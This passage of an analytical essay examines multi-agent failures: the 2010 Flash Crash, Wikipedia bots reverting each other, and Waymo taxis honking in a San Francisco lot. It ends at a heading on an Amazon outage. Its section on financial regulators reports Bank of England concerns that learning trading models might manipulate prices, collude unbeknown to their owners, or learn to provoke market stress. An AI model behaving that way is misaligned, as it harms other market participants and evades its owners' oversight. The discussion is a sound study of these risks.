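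Apart from the loop, there was a real surplus of sellers. In the 13 minutes after 2:32, investors who were building up or cutting positions for the longer term sold over 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, these investors would have bought slightly more than they sold if everyone else had behaved the same way. They would probably have behaved differently, since some of the buyers came in only because the price had dropped. Still, the order was clearly large for those few minutes, even though its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day.

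Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". But the regulators' staff gave prominence to the sale, and later explanations can be read partly as attempts to shift attention to someone else.

### Whether the fast traders changed their behaviour

Some suspected that high-frequency traders had panicked or turned against the market when prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side and the time to the nearest second. The records covered more than 15,000 accounts.

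They classified accounts by how they traded, because traders in the E-mini have no official roles. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded regularly on 3 to 5 May but kept its holdings small relative to its trading volume, both during the day and at the close. The 16 busiest intermediaries were classed as high-frequency traders, and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. Over those three days, the high-frequency traders handled 34% of all volume and the market makers 10%. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May regardless of how they traded that day.

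Neither group was likely to absorb the mutual fund's sale of 75,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500.

For each second, Kirilenko and colleagues then compared the change in a group's holdings with the price change in that second and in the 20 seconds before it. They estimated this relationship on ordinary days and checked whether it shifted while prices fell on 6 May. For the high-frequency traders, only one of the estimated differences was statistically significant, and together the differences gave little evidence of a change. The relationship did change for the market makers, although they held what they had bought early in the crash until after the five-second stop.

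Despite this finding, high-frequency traders can still harm other traders. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that these firms regularly trade just ahead of a price move. On the three earlier days, they did 34% of the aggressive selling (selling that accepts an existing bid), but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped, so they often took the last good bids and left slower traders with worse ones. They did much the same on 6 May. On a calm day, this costs other traders a fraction of a cent on the dollar. During the crash, they traded this way while a very large seller was in the market and the order book was almost empty.

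Kyle's slides draw a similar distinction between the fast traders' earlier and later effects. The traders first softened the fall by buying, then made it worse by selling what they had bought. They could do both while following a single rule, which was to buy a little, hold it briefly and never let their holdings build up.

This is the strongest evidence for explaining the crash by feedback. If the fast traders reacted to prices on 6 May as they had on 3 May, we need not suppose they had a new motive, and the three failure modes have little to explain in their behaviour. But Kirilenko and colleagues could see only completed trades, so they would have missed a firm that quietly cancelled its bids. They also combined the 16 accounts, which could hide one firm that stopped trading and another that traded more. They describe their results as patterns and make no causal claims. Hammond and colleagues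 summarise the research since 2010 as showing that high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances, which seems fair.

### A break between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to a breakdown in the arbitrage that normally connects the E-mini to other markets. A seller of E-minis ordinarily benefits from buyers in those markets, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell shares to investors who may not trade E-minis at all. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has to rely on bidders in the E-mini market alone, and selling can become extremely expensive.

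As an invented example, suppose buyers of the E-mini would take 1,000 contracts near the current price, and buyers of SPY and individual shares would take the equivalent of another 9,000. With arbitrage working, a sale of 5,000 E-mini contracts moves the price a little, but without arbitrage the same sale is five times what buyers would take near that price.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". It is also slightly at odds with the regulators' account, in which trading firms said in interviews that they were buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares throughout the worst minutes. Both can be true if arbitrage continued but was too small or too slow. The regulators' staff thought prices might have moved so fast that arbitrageurs were "either unable or unwilling" to supply enough bids.

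One reason could have been bad information. According to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, the economist Aldrich and his co-authors found that SPY prices in the public record of trades became increasingly out of date, starting at about the same time as the crash. Arbitrageurs need two reliable prices, so they have good reason to wait if they doubt one of them.

There is separate evidence that the crash in shares was worse because trading was spread across many venues. *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, a CFA Institute summary of work by Ananth Madhavan, reports that measures of this spread help to explain the extreme price movements.

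Of Hammond and colleagues' risk factors, network effects best fit this kind of explanation. The explanation doesn't depend on whether the seller and the arbitrageurs wanted the same thing. They had good reason to trade with each other, but the link that would have let them do so cheaply failed.

### Navinder Sarao's deceptive orders

In April 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and the spoofer profits by trading at those prices. Sarao's program kept large sell orders slightly above the best price on offer and moved them as the market moved, so that hardly anybody could buy from them.

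Sarao fought extradition and lost, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He agreed to give up about $12.9 million in gains. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for no further prison time, partly because he had helped them with other cases. Neither offence required proof that he had caused the crash, so the conviction doesn't show how much he contributed to it.

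The case that he was not a major cause is fairly strong. By the regulators' own account, his fake orders on 6 May were worth about $170 million to $200 million, and he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. The mutual fund actually sold $1.9 billion of contracts as the market fell. The authorities argued that his orders had made the order book look lopsided for more than two hours, which would have encouraged buyers to hold back before the fund's sale began. That could have helped thin out the bids, but he had used the same method on many other days without a crash. According to WatersTechnology, Aldrich and his co-authors concluded that the charges were probably overblown.

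If Sarao had been the main cause, goals would explain much more of the crash, because he wanted other traders to misread the market and profited from their mistakes. Hammond and colleagues set a precedent for such a case by classifying another of their case studies, about AI agents that learn to manipulate financial markets, under both conflict and information asymmetries. Even so, Sarao's goal would explain only why the false signal was in the order book. His orders could move prices only because the rules of other people's programs made them react to that signal.

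### Whose goals mattered, and when

The traders in the crash had different aims, and some of them could change course while it was happening.

| Group | What the owners wanted | How they reacted to the fall | Would different goals have changed this at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund | Protection for its shares | Program followed volume and ignored price | No, unless somebody stepped in |
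| High-frequency traders | Many small gains and little risk | Bought, then sold on at their usual limits | Apparently not |
| Arbitrageurs | Gains from price gaps | Bought E-minis and sold shares, but not enough | Perhaps, where people were deciding |
| Dealers in shares | A margin on each trade without heavy losses | Systems paused, then people decided whether to return | Yes |
| Small investors with stop-loss orders | A limit on their losses | Standing order sold after the price fell | No |

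For the programs, the answer is much the same as for the textbook. If a single charity had owned every account in the E-mini and wanted only a calm market, but had left all the programs as they were, the price would have followed the same path down to 1,056. The owners' goals mattered earlier, when the mutual fund chose a setting that ignored price and the fast traders chose low limits on their holdings. The investigators could only speculate about why the mutual fund was in such a hurry, and suggested the late hour as a possible reason.

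The share dealers' systems, by contrast, were designed to hand the decision back to people, who then weighed the risk of staying in the market. They worried that the prices they saw might be errors, that their losses might grow, and that something terrible had happened that they had not yet heard about. They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them holding half of a deal. This last fear was well founded, because the exchanges did cancel some trades that evening.

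Withdrawal under these conditions resembles a bank run. A dealer who keeps bidding alongside others shares the sell orders with them and earns a normal margin, but one who keeps bidding alone has to buy from everyone. Each dealer therefore has reason to do what the others do. On the overfished lake, by contrast, fishing heavily was each crew's better choice whatever the other did. The dealers were rivals, so the strict label for their joint withdrawal would be conflict, although it more closely resembles a failure to coordinate. The dealers' goals explain part of the withdrawal, because a dealer with a strong enough reason to stay would have stayed.

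A duty to keep quoting is meant to give dealers a reason to stay in the market, but dealers satisfied the wording of the rule with stub quotes, such as bids of a penny. The E-mini market had no such duty.

### Who lost, and whether the outcome was inefficient

Even the broad definition of conflict requires a Pareto-inefficient outcome. Pareto inefficiency is harder to establish for the crash than for the textbook, because a price that hurts the seller benefits the buyer.

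In futures trading, one side's gain equals the other side's loss, apart from fees. A contract sold at 1,056 points brought in $52,800. Four and a half minutes earlier, when the price was more than 5% higher, it would have brought in at least $2,700 more. By 3:08, less than half an hour later, the price had nearly returned to its earlier level, so anyone who had bought at the bottom and held until then had gained about what the seller had lost. Most of the surplus contracts went to a group that Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic traders, which probably included arbitrageurs. A calmer afternoon would have been better for the mutual fund and worse for anyone who bought near the bottom.

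The fall in the E-mini was therefore not clearly Pareto-inefficient for the people who traded in it. Markets also exist to spread risk, and investors who wanted a hedge at 2:45 could not get one at a sensible price, which was a loss with no matching gain for anyone else. But an alternative that avoided this loss would still have taken away the buyers' bargains. For everyone to have done better, the buyers would have had to be compensated, and on 6 May there was no way to do that.

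The cancelled trades are a clearer case of inefficiency, at least for the buyer, the seller and the dealer who would usually arrange their trade. Suppose a share worth $40 at 2:40 then had no real bids, and a small investor's stop-loss order sold it for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the trade, so the buyer lost the bargain and the investor got the share back. Both could have gained from an ordinary trade near $40, and the dealer would have earned a margin.

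Under the 60% threshold, the exchanges cancelled the trade if an investor had sold a $40 share for $15, but not if the investor had sold it for $17. In the second case, the seller lost $23 and the buyer kept the gain. Whether the outcome was Pareto-inefficient therefore depends on which trades one considers, and partly on which trades the exchanges chose to cancel after the market closed.

The market as a whole is best described as mixed-motive. Buyers and sellers have completely opposed interests in the price of any single trade, but they share an interest in a market where prices make sense and somebody is always willing to trade. Firms that do best when the market breaks down may be an exception.

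### Where the taxonomy puts the crash

Hammond and colleagues mark two risk factors for the flash crash, network effects and destabilising dynamics, and leave all three failure modes blank.

These two marks correspond closely to the two halves of the afternoon. The volume loop in the E-mini is a destabilising dynamic, and the spread of selling to SPY and then to individual shares is a network effect. Leaving the failure modes blank also seems right for the E-mini. The traders' preferences were too different for miscoordination, there was little or no cooperation, and it is doubtful whether most of the E-mini trades had an inefficient outcome.

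The crash arguably deserves an extra mark under information asymmetries. Only the mutual fund knew that its sale was a hedge and would stop at 75,000 contracts. Dealers watching prices collapse couldn't tell whether the sellers had terrible news, and firms gave fear of such news as one of their reasons for pulling out. If the fund had announced its plan in advance, some buyers might have stayed, though others might have sold first to profit from the expected fall.

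The dealers' withdrawal also gives some support for marking the crash as conflict, but only for the shares. It was a human decision, made by rivals under pressure, and it left identifiable people worse off without any benefit in return. The table has a single row for both halves of the crash, but leaving the conflict column blank is easier to defend for the 13 minutes of selling than for the 15 minutes that followed.

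Hammond and colleagues warn in a footnote that if many trading programs use similar strategies, the same signal may lead them all to try to sell at once, even if they don't react to each other. They think the problem could become much worse if a few AI models made the decisions for many apparently different firms.

### What financial authorities say about AI trading

The first regulatory responses to the crash aimed to interrupt the loop. After its preliminary findings in May 2010, the SEC introduced trading pauses for individual S&P 500 shares, so that a rapidly falling share would get the kind of pause that had helped the E-mini. Such measures apply to every program, whatever its owner wants, and are slow to become obsolete because they stop sophisticated programs as effectively as simple ones. But they limit the damage from loops without preventing loops from starting, and Kirilenko and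 colleagues note that US government bond prices made a similarly sharp move on 15 October 2014.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system, considered the effects of trading programs that can learn in *Financial Stability in Focus*. It thought that AI could make markets more efficient, but warned that firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. This is close to the concern in Hammond and colleagues' footnote, and it could happen without anyone intending harm.

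The committee also suggested that a trading model that learns from its profits might learn to make market stress more likely, because it earns more during stress. Models might also learn to manipulate prices or collude without their owners intending or knowing it. In these scenarios, the model's objective affects its behavior while it is running. Changing what the model was rewarded for would lead it to learn different behavior, whereas the mutual fund's 2010 program would have kept selling at 9% of volume.

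In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British finance ministry for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance. It recommended stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. Such tests would have to run several firms' systems against one another, because in the 2010 crash the mutual fund's program looked like an ordinary commercial product and the high-frequency traders' programs behaved much as they had all week.

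## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages from its own account. Volunteers write bots for repetitive jobs such as repairing links, checking spelling and removing vandalism, and in 2014 bots made about 15% of all edits. Their owners broadly share the goal of improving the encyclopedia, yet the bots have undone one another's edits hundreds of thousands of times.

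*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., February 2017) reported that well-meant bots often ended up in conflict. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, November 2017) analysed the same kind of records and concluded that nearly all of the supposed fights were routine maintenance.

### Reverts and approvals

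A revert is an edit that puts a page back to an earlier version. Both teams found reverts with a program that turns the full text of each version into a short code called a hash. Identical texts have identical hashes, so if a page's third version has the same hash as its first, whoever saved the third has reverted whoever saved the second. The method does not require understanding the text, so it works in any language and can cover the whole encyclopedia, but it does not show why anyone made the change.

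Among people, repeated reverts are a fairly good sign of a dispute. Geiger and Halfaker cite earlier research in which many reverts on an article strongly predicted that Wikipedia editors had labelled it disputed, though a single revert meant little. *Dynamics of Disagreement*, a 2016 study of Wikipedia reverts, says that a revert "is not necessarily socially motivated" but treats certain consistent patterns as possible signs of negative interactions. The two 2017 papers disagree about whether such patterns mean the same thing when bots produce them.

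Before a bot may edit articles on the English Wikipedia, its owner must apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of bot programmers and other editors. The application describes a specific task, and any editor can question it. After approval, an owner who ignores complaints can lose permission to run the bot, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. Dozens of other language editions have their own bot policies or approval procedures, mostly modelled on the English ones. The discussions are public, so anyone can look up what an owner wanted a bot to do and how other editors responded.

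Applicants also have to explain how their bots will work alongside existing ones. In *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18* (2013), the proposed task overlapped with work other bots were already doing. A commenter did not object to several bots doing the same job but asked how this one would handle edit conflicts, which occur when two editors try to change a page at the same time.

### The evidence for fighting

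Tsvetkova and colleagues studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from its launch in January 2001 to 2010 or, in some languages, 2011. They identified 1,549 bots and linked each one to its owner. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other humans 3 times on average. Bots averaged 24 reverts of other bots on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese.

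These figures are averages per bot, although SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported them as totals for each edition. They also partly reflect how much bots edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that bots make far more edits than people do, and that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'.

Bots reverted each other slowly, and some exchanges continued for years. Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, while the gaps between two humans' reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that bots are slower because they work through articles in turn and can edit only so often. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), presented the length of the exchanges as a sign that people were failing to spot problems early enough.

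Bots also reverted each other more evenly than people did. Tsvetkova and colleagues kept a running score for each pair of editors, adding one whenever A reverted B and subtracting one whenever B reverted A. The score moves steadily away from zero if one editor does all the reverting and stays near zero if they take turns. Pairs of bots stayed closer to zero than pairs of humans.

Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", which wastes effort and can leave an article stuck. They attributed this to the fact that volunteers run bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and these bots may have undone each other's edits because naming rules differ slightly between languages.

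Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote of fights between bots but did not claim that the bots' owners had opposed aims. Their co-author Taha Yasseri said in a June 2017 interview (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*) that the bots were not competing and all worked towards the same goal. Under Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy, the situation he described is miscoordination.

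### Addbot and the 146,614 reverts

Geiger and Halfaker doubted that most of these reverts were failures. They begin with Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013. They first describe this, somewhat ironically, as a rampage by an out-of-control robot, then explain what the bot was doing.

Each Wikipedia article used to contain its own list of links to articles on the same subject in other languages. A subject with articles in 50 languages needed 50 × 49 = 2,450 links, and if one edition renamed its article, somebody had to correct the links in the other 49. Dozens of bots did this work for years. Then Wikidata, a central database, began storing one shared list for each subject, which made the old links unnecessary.

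On 14 February 2013 Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland, applied to have his bot, Addbot, remove these links from each article after checking that Wikidata already had them. The Bot Approvals Group discussed the plan and approved it within two days. Shoreland also obtained approval from other language editions and set up a public page for following the work. Addbot finished the job without major objections.

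The other bots' edits were useful when they were made, and deleting them later was useful too. The owners had not missed a better outcome, so there was no failure for the taxonomy to classify. Any method that equates reverts with conflict would nonetheless count the deletions as the biggest bot fight on record.

Addbot's work came after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, so it is not a source of error in their results. Geiger and Halfaker elsewhere count only 99,694 reverts between bots in English articles for the whole of 2013, so the figure of 146,614 presumably includes other kinds of page or was counted differently.

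### Redirects that change back

A redirect is a page that forwards readers from one title to another. Geiger and Halfaker reconstructed what happened to one such page, on relations between Japan and the United States:

1. In July 2008 an editor renamed the article, replacing the hyphen in "Japan-United States" with a longer dash. The hyphenated title became a redirect to the new one.
2. In February 2009 another editor renamed the article again, adding spaces around the dash. The hyphenated page now led to a title that was itself a redirect. Less than five hours later, a bot called Xqbot changed the hyphenated page to lead straight to the article.
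3. In September 2009 a third editor removed the spaces. Another bot, DarknessBot, changed the hyphenated page to lead to the unspaced title, as it had in 2008.

DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert of Xqbot's because it returned the page to an earlier text. But the two bots were running the same published code for the same purpose, and it made no difference which reached the page first. If Xqbot had made both corrections, the page would have gone through the same versions, but Tsvetkova and colleagues would have left out the revert because they excluded self-reverts.

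Each correction followed a human decision to rename the article, and neither bot's edit triggered the other's, so there was no feedback loop here either. The human editors may not have disagreed much, since Wikipedia's style guide seems to have changed between the two renamings.

Press coverage presented Xqbot and DarknessBot as the fiercest opponents. Sophos, a security company, relayed a report in The Guardian that they had fought over 3,629 articles in 2009 and 2010, with Xqbot undoing more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits. Xqbot's reverts average well under one per article, which looks much more like tidying up after pages were renamed than a struggle over any of them.

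### How many reverts were disputes

To find out how typical such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected all 924,945 reverts of one bot by another in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016. They focused on the 561,936 in articles.

They first measured how long each edit lasted before another bot undid it. The median was 62 days, and 138 days on the English Wikipedia. A long gap suggests that something changed in the meantime, such as an article's title or a Wikipedia policy. The long gaps, which the press release had treated as neglect, are therefore evidence against conflict, but weak evidence by themselves, because some bots visit a page only every month or two.

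They then counted how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same page. About 94% of the reverts were one-offs, and only 1.5% belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts. This result and the finding that bots tend to take turns can both be true, because the running score combined a pair's reverts from every article. If Xqbot reverted DarknessBot on one page and DarknessBot reverted Xqbot on another, the score would return to zero even though neither bot had responded to the other.

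Next they read the history of selected cases, including the approval requests and the discussions between owners. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and could recognise much of the work. To extend what they learnt to the full set, they used edit summaries, the short notes that bots attach to explain their changes. They identified more than 60 patterns of wording, matched each to a type of work, and checked random samples of the edits. In English articles, the reverts divided as follows:

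| Type of revert | Share | Usual reason for undoing the earlier edit |
|---|---|---|
| Links between languages | 49.4% | Somebody renamed an article, or Wikidata replaced the link |
| Double redirects | 45.2% | Somebody renamed an article |
| Notices that a page is locked | 1.2% | The lock expired |
| Categories, other notices and other routine work | 1.5% | Editors changed a decision, or a notice went out of date |
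| Identified bot fights | 1.4% | The bots' instructions clashed, or one bot malfunctioned |
| Other summaries containing "revert" | 0.4% | Possibly a dispute |
| Unclassified | 1.1% | Unknown |

The timing supports some of these explanations. Removals of lock notices peak at 7 and 30 days, the most common lengths for a lock. Reverts outside articles can be even more clearly routine. Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 reverts on a single page where some bots report suspected vandals to administrators and others delete each report once an administrator has dealt with it.

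Across the seven languages, double redirects and links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that real disputes between bots accounted for at most 4%, and probably about 0.5%. Reverts of other bots were at most 1% of bots' edits to articles, so even by the higher estimate, at most about one in 2,500 of those edits was part of a dispute.

The lower estimate depends heavily on the classification. Geiger and Halfaker found 30,642 reverts, about 5.5% of the total, that occurred within 180 days of the original edit and belonged to a repeated exchange on the same page. They set aside nine-tenths of these as routine work, mostly on links between languages, and the remaining 3,007 make up the 0.5% in their estimate. If some of the link bots were working from incompatible naming rules, as Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected, the true share would be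 higher. Geiger and Halfaker admit that they could not examine cases in other languages as thoroughly as English ones.

Their data also cover different years. Wikidata's replacement of links in 2013 added a huge number of harmless reverts, so disputes may have made up a larger share of reverts in the earlier decade. The median time to a revert in English articles rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016, and Geiger and Halfaker think this may be partly because disputes declined as Wikipedia's bot policies improved. Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so he had some interest in the outcome. But he and Geiger published their data and code for others to check, and even the 5.5%, which does not rely on edit summaries, is a small share.

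Edit summaries are not entirely reliable, because they describe what an owner programmed a bot to do, even when the bot does something else. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to rescue references with dead links by adding archived copies. A bug made it delete part of each reference instead, while its summaries still described a rescue. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back. The two bots made 41 reverts in four days on one article about the Central African Republic, and they made 396 across 15 pages.

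The owners agreed completely about what should happen to the references, and a bug caused what is one of the clearest cases in the data of bots undoing each other's edits. When several editors complained, CyberBot II's owner switched it off, found the bug and fixed it. In the terms that Sourbut, Hammond and Wood use for delegation, this was a failure of control, since one program had stopped doing what its owner wanted.

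### Task conflict and process conflict

Geiger and Halfaker distinguish three kinds of conflict, which they borrow from research on human teams. Task conflict is disagreement about what people should do, as when one bot's owner wants to remove images that lack a proper copyright justification and another owner wants to keep them. Process conflict is disagreement about how to do it, as when both owners want to remove such images but have different ideas of what a proper justification looks like. Relationship conflict is personal, as when an angry owner writes a bot to undo everything another bot has done.

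In each of these cases, one bot removes an image or a passage and another puts it back. The edit records look the same in each case, and could look the same even if the owners didn't disagree, so they don't prove that anyone's goals were opposed or even that anything went wrong. The evidence about goals is in the owners' instructions, the approval requests and what the owners did when somebody told them about the reverts.

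Task conflict and process conflict correspond roughly to conflict and miscoordination in the taxonomy. Owners in a task conflict want different outcomes, so their dispute usually counts as conflict in the taxonomy too. Process conflict is often closer to miscoordination, because people who share an aim may care more about agreeing on one method than about which method they choose.

Geiger and Halfaker give an example of process conflict from August 2009, when editors decided to move articles about Super NES games into a category with the console's full name. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles, but forgot to change a redirect from the long category name to the short one. RussBot followed the redirect and moved everything back, and Cydebot then reversed RussBot's changes. Both bots were following instructions from the same community, but the redirect was out of date. RussBot's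 owner soon noticed, removed the redirect, and suggested to Cydebot's owner how to prevent the problem in future.

### Mathbot and FrescoBot

The longest loop that Geiger and Halfaker describe began in April 2010. Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics. A link in Wikipedia's markup can have two parts, the title of the page it leads to and the text that readers see. Mathbot wrote out both parts even when they were identical, so its link to the philosopher Xenocrates contained his name twice. FrescoBot was programmed to shorten such links, which didn't change the text readers saw. Each time it shortened one, Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form.

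This continued until October 2012 and produced 41 reverts. Each round had two reverts, so there were about 20 rounds in 30 months, or one every six weeks, which fits with FrescoBot running every month or two. The links were therefore in FrescoBot's form for about a day in each round and in Mathbot's form for the rest. Every round returned the page to exactly the same state, so the changes did not grow or shrink, and the loop could have continued for as long as both bots were running.

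As with the booksellers' programs, the relevant goals are the owners', and Geiger and Halfaker found no fundamental disagreement between them. The same lists without the wasted edits would have been a slightly better outcome. Under the strict definition this is miscoordination, although Geiger and Halfaker call it task conflict because the programs themselves had opposing tasks. Both rules were fixed, so different goals would not have stopped the loop. The owners did not know it was happening, and the developer fixed it when somebody finally raised it on a discussion page.

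There was also a real conflict over Mathbot's lists. The bot linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a title. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, so other bots replaced the links to redirects, and Mathbot put them back at its next update. In the edit records, this conflict looks just like the dispute with FrescoBot.

This time, pointing out the problem did not solve it. Mathbot's owner insisted that the links made the lists more useful to mathematics editors and asked the other owners to make an exception. They refused, arguing that lists for internal use did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles. The argument lasted two months, ran to 17,500 words and involved dozens of people. The owners eventually agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors elsewhere.

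The owners' goals were partly opposed, and their settlement shows that an outcome acceptable to both sides was available, so this case fits the definition of conflict. This partial opposition explains why the owners kept the rules after learning of the problem, and why resolving it took two months of negotiation instead of one message.

### The response and a later study

Halfaker (2017) had already raised the main objection in June, in a review for The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. He complained that Tsvetkova and colleagues had not considered whether they were really measuring conflict. The Oxford interview appeared five days later and did not mention his review. In the interview, Luciano Floridi, another co-author, concluded that good mechanisms do not guarantee a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration. This is reasonable general advice, but Wikipedia already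 had such rules, and they had helped to organise much of the work that looked like fighting.

The original paper had already conceded that disagreements were a small proportion of the bots' editing, and that the conflict had probably ended when Wikidata took over the links. The closest thing to a reply came seven years later, when Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Human-machine social systems* that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict". They attributed the reverts to routine maintenance or to conflicts between the bots' owners, which is close to what Geiger and Halfaker had found.

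*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student project by Newcomb and Mangane at the University of Minnesota, examined four busy bots on the English Wikipedia during the first three weeks of January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. Two of the bots mostly reverted themselves while updating lists and tables. A third had malfunctioned and put footballers in the wrong category. When people reverted the fourth bot's edits to articles, they were also undoing a human's edit in 93% of cases, so the bot's correction disappeared along with what it had corrected. The samples were small, and three weeks could easily miss a loop as slow as FrescoBot's, but the results are consistent with those of the larger study.

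The original interpretation nevertheless remains in use. In October 2026, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner again cited the 2017 paper in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* to illustrate how software agents "may even develop persistent conflicts". Mathbot and FrescoBot are a fair example of a persistent loop, but Xqbot and DarknessBot, the pair featured in press coverage, were mostly doing the same job.

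## One owner, shared goals: Waymo's honking cars and the Amazon Web Services outage

Wikipedia's bots had different owners, who mostly wanted the same encyclopedia, though a few disagreed outright. In each of the two incidents in this section, a single firm owned all the programs involved, so there was no other owner to disagree with. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis honked at each other at night in a San Francisco car park. In October 2025, two copies of the same Amazon program together erased the address of a database that many other services relied on. Most of what we know about the causes comes from the two firms, which have the records but also reputations to protect.

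### A horn for distracted drivers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, programmed its cars to honk long before they carried paying passengers in San Francisco. Waymo's *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016) explains that human drivers, unlike the cars, get distracted and can't see in every direction, so a honk can alert someone who is backing out of a blind driveway. Engineers first played the horn only inside the car, while test drivers noted whether each beep was appropriate. The software might sound two short, quiet pips if another vehicle was reversing slowly towards the car, and it used one long blast for more urgent situations.

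The cars that woke people in 2024 had a newer rule to honk if another car came too close while reversing towards them. Waymo said the rule was meant to prevent low-speed collisions and had worked well in the city (CBS News, *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*). Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, said the company wanted to reduce even the collisions that were not its cars' fault (Pena, 2024, *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*).

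Cruise, a competitor, had reached the same conclusion. Its *To honk or not to honk that is the question* explains that the company originally designed its driverless cars not to honk, to avoid adding to street noise. Cruise then found that other drivers' inattention caused many incidents on the road, including some in which drivers backed into a stationary Cruise car.

A Waymo car's horn works as a correction when the other driver is human. If someone reverses toward the car without looking, the gap shrinks and the car honks. The driver then looks round and stops, which removes the cause of the honking.

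When the reversing car is another Waymo instead of one with a human driver, the honk achieves nothing. The reversing car has presumably already detected the car behind it and planned to stop short. If it normally stops within the distance that sets off the horn, it will be honked at every time it parks. According to Digital Trends, Nihalani accepted that there was no good reason for one driverless car to honk at another in a car park.

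### Two patches in three weeks

Waymo had rented a lot at Second and Harrison Streets, where its cars waited and recharged between rides. The honking began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived on the 13th floor of a building overlooking the lot, set up a livestream on 5 August. She noticed that the honking got worse when cars bunched up or when the line of waiting cars reached the street. Randol White, another resident, told CBS News that his neighbours said it peaked at about 4 a.m.

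Waymo first said only that its cars "may briefly honk" in its lots and that a fix was on the way. In the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024), White objected to the word "briefly" and said he had contacted the company but had not heard back. The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024) later reported that the cars had honked for hours every night for two and a half weeks.

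The company then updated the software. It did not publish the details, but the change seems to have silenced the horn only inside the lot. The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* reports that on the first night after the update, several cars missed the lot and drove into a cul-de-sac beside Tung's building, where they got in one another's way and honked. Waymo stopped its cars from using the cul-de-sac and treated the neighbours to ice cream.

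After a couple of quiet days, so many cars came back at once that they had to queue in the street. One reversed towards the cars behind it. The next car honked and reversed too, which made the one behind it do the same, and so on down the line.

On Monday 19 August, Nihalani apologised on Tung's livestream. He said Waymo had now updated all its cars, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. This second patch seems to have worked, since The Star wrote at the end of September that the honking had stopped.

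The first patch probably failed because it tied the exception to a place, when the problem depended on whether the other car was also a Waymo. Outside the lot, Waymo cars in a queue with only other Waymo cars still honked at each other pointlessly. An exception for other Waymo cars would have addressed the cause more directly, and the company told Pena that it would love to have a feature that identified them. It would be better still if one car could send another a message confirming that it had detected it and would stop, because this would replace the horn with information the other car could use.

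It is doubtful whether the honking was a feedback loop. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* says that the rule led to chain reactions in the lot, but Waymo told CBS News only that it "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often" there. Frequent parking could explain a lot of noise without any chain reaction. In an invented example, if 30 cars each reversed twice a night and came too close to two others each time, they would produce 120 honks without any car reacting to a horn.

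The queue in the street involved a chain reaction, since each car's reversing set off the next. But a chain reaction in a line of ten cars ends at the tenth. To form a loop, it would have had to make the first car reverse again, perhaps because the cars had moved forward into the gaps. Nobody has reported whether that happened.

### How two copies of a program erased an address

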